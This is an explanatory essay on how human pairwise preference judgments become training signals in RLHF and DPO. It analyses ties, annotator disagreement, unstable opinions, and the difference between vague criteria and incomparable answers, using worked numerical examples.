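# Vague criteria and incomparable answers in human preference judgments for AI training

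## How human comparisons become a training signal

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments about which of two outputs is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator, a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the one that better meets some criterion, most often helpfulness. Training on many thousands of these judgments makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that annotators picked.

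Some comparisons are easy, for instance when one answer gets the facts wrong. Others make an annotator hesitate or divide a group of annotators, which can happen for two different reasons. The criterion may be vague, so that the meaning of "more helpful" does not settle which answer fits it better. A rubric (written instructions that say what the criterion includes and how its parts count) could then settle it. Or the answers may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. A rubric will still produce a ranking, but that ranking comes from the rubric and does not show that one answer is better.

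A person who has just learned that she has a chronic illness asks a chatbot what to expect. Answer A is complete and frank, covering the usual course of the disease, the likely complications and the side effects of treatment. Answer B is shorter and gentler. It gives the main points, leaves the worse possibilities for later and invites questions. Both are accurate, and an annotator has to say which is more helpful.

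### From a label to a score

The method was used for agents before chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compares short segments of an agent's behaviour, and these comparisons replace the reward that the environment would normally supply. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. That model then writes several answers to each prompt, and people compare them. The developers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. According to the textbook, teams repeat this loop many times in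 production.

Developers now combine RLHF with other training. When a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics or coding, they reward correctness directly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's open language models, describes RLHF as a separate stage after this training, meant to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. Human comparisons matter most for questions like the frightened patient's, because no program can check whether A or B is the better reply.

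Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, state as follows, with r(A) for the score of answer A:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable, which means making this loss small across the whole dataset:

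loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. The loss is 0.31 if she does and 1.31 if she picks B.

It helps to see what the loss does with a divided group. Suppose a share p of annotators picks A. The average loss is lowest where sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = p, so the best gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)). A 60–40 split gives a gap of about 0.41, and an even split gives a gap of zero. (A real reward model rarely gets enough labels on one pair to fit it this exactly, and has to generalise from similar pairs.)

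The last step, policy training, can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour in the trained model. It adjusts the model that writes the answers to maximise the expected score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi give the known solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. This multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.1, the 60–40 split becomes a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either answer would end up writing the frank one about 58 times for every gentle one, though actual training may not reach this theoretical optimum. If annotators split exactly evenly, the factor is 1 and the starting odds don't change.

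Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same equation without a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives β times the log of the trained model's probability of writing the answer divided by the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so developers can put the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss and train directly on the comparisons. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO still converts pairwise choices into one score per answer. Both methods are in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model but collects no new human labels for it, because an existing open reward model scores everything the new model writes.

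The other current variant uses an AI judge, a language model that compares the answers in place of a person. This scales well but, according to the textbook, may carry the judge's biases into the labels. A generative reward model is similar. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a further change, replacing the single overall score with the mean of per-rubric scores. If one rubric covered completeness and another covered kindness, a plain mean would treat a point of one as worth a point of the other.

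### Where completeness enters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes the whole procedure as turning noisy preference data into a latent utility function, a hidden scale of value on which every answer has a place. Such a scale relies on an assumption decision theorists call completeness, which holds that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

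Giving each answer a single number presupposes completeness, meaning that for any two answers, either one is better or they are equally good. No pair of numbers can represent two answers when neither is better and they are not equal. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the general point that a single global reward function presupposes completeness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the same assumption earlier, in the labelling, where annotators must choose and cannot say that two answers are incomparable to them. Adding an "incomparable" option would fix the labelling, but the scores still could not represent that label.

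I think the scores are defensible as forecasts of people's choices if the reward model is considered alone. If people cannot rank A and B and pick more or less at random, then P = 0.5 is a good forecast. This defence fails for policy training, which tries to increase the score and so turns a forecast of choices into a standard of quality. Under that standard, for any two answers the model could write, either one is better or they are equal.

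### What annotators can choose, and what happens to ties

Label options differ considerably between datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 samples, each labeled by three to five independent annotators. Annotators judge one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which the dataset records on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. They can also mark that neither response is valid, but they cannot record a tie or say "I can't rank these".

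How the team processes the grades matters as much as the buttons annotators choose from. The team removes any sample that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. For each remaining sample, it keeps the three grades that agree most with one another. If those three differ by more than 2, it discards the sample; otherwise, it rounds their average. Samples that round to zero stay in the public release, but the team does not train reward models on them.

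For a pair like the two answers to the patient, the number of annotators can determine whether a disagreement disappears from the training data or becomes a firm label. Three grades that point in different directions without differing by more than 2 must be a mix of −1 and +1, which averages to +1/3 or −1/3 and rounds to zero. So every pair that reaches the reward model has three retained grades pointing in the same direction. If three annotators split two to one, the pair drops out. If five split three to two, with the majority all choosing +2 and the minority −2, the two dissenting grades drop out as outliers and the pair enters the training data as a clear win for B.

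Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect), and credit part of it to this filtering. The figure therefore doesn't show how often annotators disagreed before it. They also found that one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm grades, near −2 and +2, while the other vendor's annotators, who judged the multilingual samples, hedged more. They guess that the vendors train people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training is the cause, some of the hesitation in a dataset, or the lack of it, reflects what vendors told their annotators.

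On Arena, a public site formerly known as LMArena and Chatbot Arena, users send their own prompt to two anonymous models and vote for A, B, "tie" or "both bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) counts 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with 35.8% for A, 36.7% for B, and 27.5% for "tie" and "both bad" combined. The site tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure, and the votes do not capture the indecision of users who leave without voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a Bradley-Terry model uses the votes to rank the competing systems. Some votes are also used in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists a subset of Arena votes, alongside HelpSteer3, among the data for its generative reward model.

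The basic Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so it can't handle ties. One common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Older work with robots did this too. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an interface with the options left, right and equal, which stores left and right as 0 and 1, or the reverse, and equal as 0.5. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena treats a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which pulls the two ratings together. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Human level representation?*, a user quotes old rating code that also gave "both bad" the same 0.5 as a tie. The post is weak evidence of what Arena does now, but it shows how easily two different judgments can end up as the same number.

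Tang and colleagues tested whether a tie means that two models are equally good, using three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They predicted each vote from the ratings so far. Ratings that ignored ties predicted better, by a relative 1–3%, even though the votes being predicted still included ties. Models with close ratings did not tie noticeably more often. GPT-4.1 also labelled 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, and somewhat less likely than average on the most subjective prompts. This is some evidence against treating a tie as a sign that the comparison was hard. Many ties probably occur because both models gave the same correct answer to a simple question.

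Other teams delete ties. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites and lists removing all ties among its steps for high quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government's Compar:IA arena, follows earlier work in dropping ties and turns without a vote. A few interfaces let annotators avoid a forced choice. NVIDIA documents a comparison tool with a five-step scale that includes a tie, a "both bad" mark and an explicit skip. Skipping keeps a forced guess out of the data but doesn't record why the annotator skipped.

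### Hesitation, conflict and the two diagnoses

The datasets make it hard to tell hesitant labels from conflicting ones. A label is hesitant when an annotator comparing the two answers to the patient cannot say which is more helpful. Labels conflict when the same annotator picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, or when some annotators pick A and others B. Either can occur without the other. Five annotators can split three to two without any of them being in doubt. They can also all hesitate and then, because they have to choose, all click the longer answer.

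Benavoli and colleagues argue that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable may choose at random, and so may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. She will then look irrational in the data, although she was inconsistent only because she had no way to answer that the options were incomparable.

Pairwise data can also hide how a group is divided. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models and two imaginary populations. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equal-sized groups each have a different ranking. The two populations produce identical pairwise results, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same ranking, with a, b and c on top, even though 40% of the first population considers those three models the worst.

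In the patient example, careful annotators might read both answers and still hesitate. If they hesitate because the criteria are vague, the remedy is better instructions. Someone has to decide how much completeness counts against comfort for a newly diagnosed person, write it down, and send the pair out again. The existing buttons and reward model can stay. If the answers are incomparable, annotators need a way to report that, and the preference model (the statistical model that predicts their labels) has to represent it as something other than a tie.

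A team that mistakes a vague criterion for incomparability gives up on labels that a paragraph of guidance might have recovered. If the team instead mistakes incomparable answers for a vague criterion and writes a rule to decide between them, the guidance will still seem to work, because annotators who follow the same rule tend to agree. The reward model then learns the rule-writer's choice as if it were something the annotators had found in the answers, and policy training can amplify that choice as it amplified the 60–40 split.

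## Noise, missing opinions, missing facts and disagreement between people

An annotator may hesitate between the frank answer A and the gentle answer B, or a group may split over them, for reasons other than a vague criterion or incomparability. She may have skimmed the answers, have no view on how to talk to a newly diagnosed patient, or lack a fact that would decide the matter. The answers may be almost equally good. Or each annotator may be sure of her choice, but different annotators want different things. Each cause has its own check, which a team should run before it rewrites the rubric or gives up on ranking the answers.

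To detect inattention, the team shows the same pair again later. An annotator who misread B will often correct herself, and one who clicks at random will contradict herself even on easy pairs. An annotator with no settled opinion also changes her answer, but she tends to follow cues that shouldn't matter, so the team can test for this by swapping the order of the answers or rewording the question. If a fact is missing, the team can supply it. For example, an annotator may not know whether the patient asked to be told everything, and may rank the answers readily once she does. If two answers are nearly equal, a small improvement to one of them, such as adding the number of a good patient helpline, should decide the comparison. Philosophers treat cases where a small improvement doesn't decide it as evidence of incomparability. If values differ between people, each annotator gives the same answer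 every time, with all the facts and under any wording, but the annotators still disagree with each other.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement samples that had been left out of HelpSteer2's public release. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

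They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers classified another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause and agreed moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
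| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. The figures are evidence against the idea that dissenting annotators are mostly careless. But missing facts may explain a fair number of these cases. One annotator can overlook an error that another spots, which leads them to disagree about the answer. When a prompt has two readings, annotators don't know what the user wanted.

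Length, the largest category, is harder to interpret. Some people may prefer short answers, or annotators may not have been told how much detail counts towards helpfulness. The study's classifications were based only on reading the pairs. To separate these explanations, annotators would have to judge the same pairs again with more information or a more precise question, which the study didn't ask them to do.

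The paper's results on reward models have held up better as a warning that a model can score a strongly divided pair almost as decisively as an agreed one. One model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, put an average gap of 1.57 points between the answers when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the combined one didn't fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. These were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure (AUROC) where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

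*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites this finding as a reason not to treat a fitted scale parameter as a measure of annotation noise. Other researchers have since asked whether the individual predilections exist.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether annotators have preferences before combining them. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed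 preference carries some information, because the person is weighing things she cares about, but a different wording may bring other considerations to mind and produce a different answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories and recommend a treatment for each. Developers should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, developers should ask better questions and interpret the annotations cautiously. For measurement artifacts, where the annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task, they should fix the interface or improve screening. They should use only genuine preferences, which may still be somewhat unsettled, as a training signal.

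Most preference datasets never show an annotator the same item twice, so the team used two that allow something close to it. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset asks annotators to compare two answers, so the results are limited evidence about pairwise labels. An annotator whose scores drift upward may still rank the same answer first every time.

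The team used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. It called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Neither overall rate is reliable. In a robustness check on PRISM with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with 20%. The PluriHarms rate includes pairs of prompts that deserve different ratings, such as a question about how a school records grades and one about what personal details it keeps on its pupils.

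Better evidence comes from three PluriHarms prompt pairs that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 paired ratings, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings of those two prompts also differed by about 15 points, so some people may have seen a real difference in the wording. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but these changes don't show up in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3.

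In PRISM, the team found 44 cases where one person had rated the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitudes, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. One annotator gave a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The team read this as a constructed preference because the reply could be called balanced or evasive.

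These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relies heavily on the topic. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Carelessness could explain the "Hello" scores just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. They accept, however, that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that an absent opinion and a very unstable one can produce identical ratings.

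A more serious difficulty is that the paper's formal model of a binary comparison leaves out incomparability. In the model, an annotator prefers one item, prefers the other, or has no genuine preference. She can't conclude, after careful thought, that neither is better and they aren't equal. If the interface forces an annotator who thinks this to choose, she may well pick differently on different days, as Benavoli and colleagues pointed out. The diagnostics would then misclassify her considered judgment as a non-attitude or a constructed preference. They can also mistake a lack of opinion for a genuine preference, since an annotator with no opinion who always clicks the longer answer will pass every repeat test.

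### Does inconsistency change the group's verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that it does, but they support this with a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected under random grouping. Annotators below the median on this ratio rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than annotators above it did, and the ratio's correlation with the average harm rating was −0.65.

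The team also simulated small panels, drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Their main result is that removing high-ratio annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts flip when only low-ratio annotators vote and 11 when only high-ratio annotators do. It is unclear how those counts lead to the 18.6% figure.

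The ratio is a poor guide to whether someone has stable opinions, because it involves no repeated ratings. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who carefully separates them will get a higher ratio than one who reacts to the topic and scores all its prompts similarly. Removing the careful annotator would make the verdicts harsher without making them more trustworthy. The correlation does show that filtering out certain annotators can shift the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

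Their more modest proposal is to repeat some items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators don't remember their first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. That seems worth paying, provided the team doesn't treat every changed answer as worthless.

### When every annotator is steady

Suppose the repeats show that three annotators know their own minds. A third answer, C, begins by asking the patient how much she wants to know. The annotators rank the answers as follows:

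- Annotator 1: A, then B, then C
- Annotator 2: B, then C, then A
- Annotator 3: C, then A, then B

Each annotator ranks all three answers, but no two answers appear in the same order in all three rankings. If the group accepts only unanimous preferences, it has none. Majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking, because two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score, although no annotator thinks any two of them are equally good.

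Each annotator can compare the answers, so their disagreement doesn't show that the answers are incomparable. The group lacks a shared ranking, and it needs a decision about whose preferences count for what, or perhaps different answers for different users.

All three annotators might instead agree, after discussion, that neither A nor B is better and that they aren't equally good either. If forced to choose, they might split two to one or all pick A. Disagreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for incomparability, and a team that uses split votes to find incomparable answers will collect many false cases and miss some real ones.

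### Why pairwise labels can't recover the types of annotator

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a split vote reveals when each label is anonymous and annotators must pick a side. In their model some people may be unable or unwilling to rank a pair, and the interface makes them toss a fair coin. The 60–40 split from the previous section then fits each of these populations, among many others:

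| Population | Picks A | Same person changes her answer on a repeat | Would decline to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% cannot rank the pair | 60% | 40% | 80% |

A developer who sees only the "Picks A" column can't tell these populations apart, however many labels she buys. Yet she should probably treat them differently, by averaging out the wavering in the first row, considering separate models for the two camps in the second, and finding out why people can't rank the pair in the third.

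Repeated labels help because they separate a wavering person from a divided group. Code A as +1 and B as −1, take each person's long-run average answer to the pair, and let τ be the variance of those averages across people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with herself) = τ / 2

Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time in all three populations. In the second population, nobody disagrees with themselves, so the gap is 0.48 and τ is 0.96. In the first, the gap and τ are both zero. But τ would also be zero if everyone were unable to rank the pair 80% of the time and picked A the other 20%. Only an option to abstain would distinguish that case from one where everyone leans slightly towards A.

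The proofs rely on assumptions that real annotation may not satisfy. People remember their earlier answers, and those who can't rank a pair may favour the longer answer instead of choosing at random with equal odds. Uneven or unknown odds make forced choices even less informative. The experiments use only synthetic data built to match the theory. Abstentions can also reflect ties, refusals or incomparability, so even a team with both repeated judgments and abstentions would still need to find out why people abstained.

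One might hope that labels on many different pairs would reveal the types of annotator even if labels on one pair can't. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that this fails when each person supplies a single pairwise label. Suppose that half the annotators weigh the features of an answer by some set of weights β, and the other half by exactly the opposite weights, −β. If the weighted difference between two answers is d for the first half, it is −d for the second, and the share of votes for the first answer is

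½ sigmoid(d) + ½ sigmoid(−d) = ½

This holds because sigmoid(−d) = 1 − sigmoid(d), so every pair of answers gets an even split, whatever β is. A population split into two strongly opposed camps therefore produces the same pairwise data as one in which nobody cares about any of the features.

A choice among three answers can distinguish two opposed camps from people who don't care. Suppose one camp wants as much detail as possible, the other wants as little as possible, and the answers are long, medium and short. If neighbouring answers differ by 2 in score for each camp, the medium answer comes first for only about 12% of people in either camp. Among people who don't care about detail, it would come first for a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is sufficient to recover the whole distribution of weights, given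 enough people and enough variety in the answers. The result assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In their model, each person's scores come from a joint normal distribution, and the correlations show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. For three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise probabilities, but best-of-three choices identify a single pattern.

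Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual estimators, which minimise an average loss over the data, cannot reliably recover from anonymous labels how much score differences vary from person to person. Two labels from each person are enough. Economists have approached the problem by assuming that there are only a few distinct preferences. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) treats inconsistent choices as imperfect attempts to follow these preferences, and shows that explaining the data with as few preferences and as few errors as possible can recover how many preferences there are.

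If labels are linked to annotators, a team might discover that some reliably pick A and others reliably pick B, but it still wouldn't know whether they value different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first would consistently choose the frank answer, A, and the second the gentle one, B, even though both might pick A if asked which was more informative. To detect this difference in interpretation, the team has to interview annotators about how they understand the criterion, or compare how groups respond across many items. Training a separate model for each group would be a mistake in this case, because the annotators have been answering different questions.

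## Vague criteria

Suppose interviews show that the annotators all understand "helpful" in the same way and know the same facts about the patient, but still cannot say whether the frank answer A or the gentle answer B is more helpful. The problem may then be that the criterion is vague. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

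Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, supposes that someone has carefully measured every male undergraduate at one university. Anyone over 220 cm is tall and anyone under 150 cm is not, but some students in between are hard to classify, and more measuring would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from ones that are hard to judge only by a particular method. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle the question.

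Many hard pairs of answers probably seem borderline only on a quick read, and it is easy to give up on them too early. Similarly, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

Borderline cases lead to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. A man of 200 cm is tall. If a man is tall, then a man 0.1 cm shorter is surely tall too. Repeating that step a thousand times leads to the conclusion that a man of 100 cm is tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle requires a series ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last.

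"Less helpful than B" can meet these conditions. Suppose A begins with so little detail that B is clearly more helpful, then gains one useful detail at a time until it covers everything the patient could want to know and clearly beats B. No single detail seems to make the difference, yet the ranking reverses somewhere along the way.

### Ambiguity, missing instructions and ignorance

An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Child" can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can clear up a misunderstanding by saying which she meant. Similarly, if some annotators read "helpful" as informative and others read it as supportive, one sentence in the guidelines can fix the problem. Borderline cases are harder to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by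 intending it. Even after the guidelines say "informative", annotators may be unable to rank a broad answer against a detailed one.

Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, nevertheless classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word has many precise readings. He adds that these readings are close to each other. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are nearly the same reading of "tall", while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. For someone writing guidelines, how close the readings are matters more than whether vagueness counts as ambiguity, because she can list two unrelated meanings and choose one, but she can't list every way of weighing detail against comfort.

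Underspecification is a gap in the instructions. "Tall" needs a comparison class, since a 100 cm toddler can be tall while a 160 cm man is not. "More helpful" needs a reader and a purpose, and the guidelines may not specify whether to judge for the patient who asked or for anyone who might type the same question. Often the team that wrote them knows what it wants but forgot to write it down. Filling the gap makes some hard pairs of answers easy to compare, but others stay hard, just as some men are still borderline tall after everyone has agreed to talk only about men.

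Mahtani contrasts vagueness with ignorance by imagining a basketball team with an exact height requirement that we don't know. A player of 183 cm either meets it or doesn't. A labelling project would be similar if the developers had chosen an exact formula for helpfulness but the vendor hadn't passed it on to the annotators. They would hesitate over the same pairs as they would with a vague criterion, but the formula would determine which answer was more helpful.

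One hesitation can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Égré notes that a judgment like "Safia is tall" usually combines uncertainty about Safia's height with uncertainty about where "tall" begins. Likewise, an annotator may be unsure how complete A is, because she doesn't know the disease, and also unsure how much completeness matters. Checking A against a medical textbook can help only with the first.

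### How a comparison can be vague

One might expect comparisons to escape the problem. "Tall" is vague, but once two men have stood against the same wall it is usually clear which is taller. Pairwise labelling seems to have the same advantage, because nobody has to say how helpful an answer must be to count as helpful. (An option to mark both answers as invalid, such as the one NVIDIA's annotators had, does need a cut-off.)

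This works for height because height has a single dimension. Helpfulness has several, and Égré points out that a word can also be vague about which features count and how to weigh them. The philosopher John Broome gives an example with colours in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colours in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder. The orange differs from pure red by being yellower and the purples by being bluer, and the meaning of "redder" doesn't seem to fix how to weigh one difference against the other.

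Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, describes models in which speakers score an item on each dimension, multiply each score by the importance of that dimension, and add up the results. Say that A scores 8 out of 10 for completeness and 4 for gentleness, while B scores 5 and 7. With weight w on completeness and 1 − w on gentleness:

score of A = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

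score of B = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

A's lead over B = 6w − 3

A is ahead if w is above 0.5 and behind if w is below 0.5. Suppose the meaning of "helpful" rules out lopsided weights in a case like the patient's but allows any w from 0.4 to 0.6. Each of these weights is then a sharpening, an admissible way to make the vague criterion exact.

| Weight on completeness | B (5, 7) | A (8, 4) | A with 0.3 more completeness | A with 1.8 more completeness |
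|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.20 | 5.60 | 5.72 | 6.32 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.15 | 6.90 |
| 0.6 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 6.58 | 7.48 |

Adding 0.3 to A's completeness improves it on every sharpening, but its lead over B becomes 6.3w − 3, which is still negative when w is below about 0.48. The improved A is therefore definitely better than the old A, but not definitely better than B. The improvement has to exceed 1.5 to put A ahead even at w = 0.4. So vague weights alone can produce a pair of answers where a small improvement to one doesn't settle which is better, a pattern that philosophers cite as evidence of incomparability.

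The example also gives numbers for the series of increasingly complete versions of A. If A's gentleness stays at 4, B wins on every sharpening when A's completeness is below 7 and loses on every sharpening when it is above 9.5. The versions in between are borderline.

A rubric that sets w to 0.6 ranks A first, one that sets it to 0.5 ranks the answers equally, and one that sets it to 0.4 ranks B first. Three teams could each write a different one of these rubrics and train their annotators to follow it. Annotators would then agree very closely within each team, but each team would produce a different label.

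A rubric can settle a particular pair without giving an exact weight. "Completeness matters somewhat more than gentleness" is vague, but every weight it allows for completeness is above 0.5 and puts A first. It wouldn't settle a comparison between A and a slightly gentler B, with a gentleness score of 7.5, because that ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.54.

The weighted sum is a simplification. Sassoon explains that adding scores suits qualities that contribute independently, and that a few low scores barely affect a sum over many dimensions. Completeness and gentleness may not be independent, because a patient who panics at the first paragraph won't take in the rest. Multiplying the scores might therefore be a better model. That gives A 32 and B 35, whereas a sum with equal weights gave a draw, so the formula can be as unsettled as the weights. The scores themselves are also doubtful,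 since nobody has an exact scale of gentleness.

Vague weights can also split a group of annotators, or lead one annotator to change her answer. Égré cites a classic experiment in which people disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is a vehicle. The mathematician Émile Borel wrote in 1907 that questions about when something is a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and proposed a smooth probability curve instead of a sharp line. Forced choices can be treated the same way. Suppose each choice reflects a weight drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then A gets half the votes before it is improved, about 68% after the improvement of 0.3, and about 98% after an improvement of 1.5. A reward model trained on the 68% split would score the improved answer above B, although the pair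 is still borderline.

### Deciding, discovering or approximating

Philosophers disagree about what makes a case borderline, and their theories imply different things about what someone is doing when she writes a rubric.

Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Mahtani explains that an admissible sharpening must fit the uncontroversial truths about a word, so the cutoff for a tall undergraduate cannot be 100 cm. In the example, "A is more helpful than B" is neither true nor false. But "Either A is more helpful, or B is, or they are equally helpful" is true, because at each weight one of the three holds, though not the same one at every weight. If A and B were incomparable, that sentence would be false.

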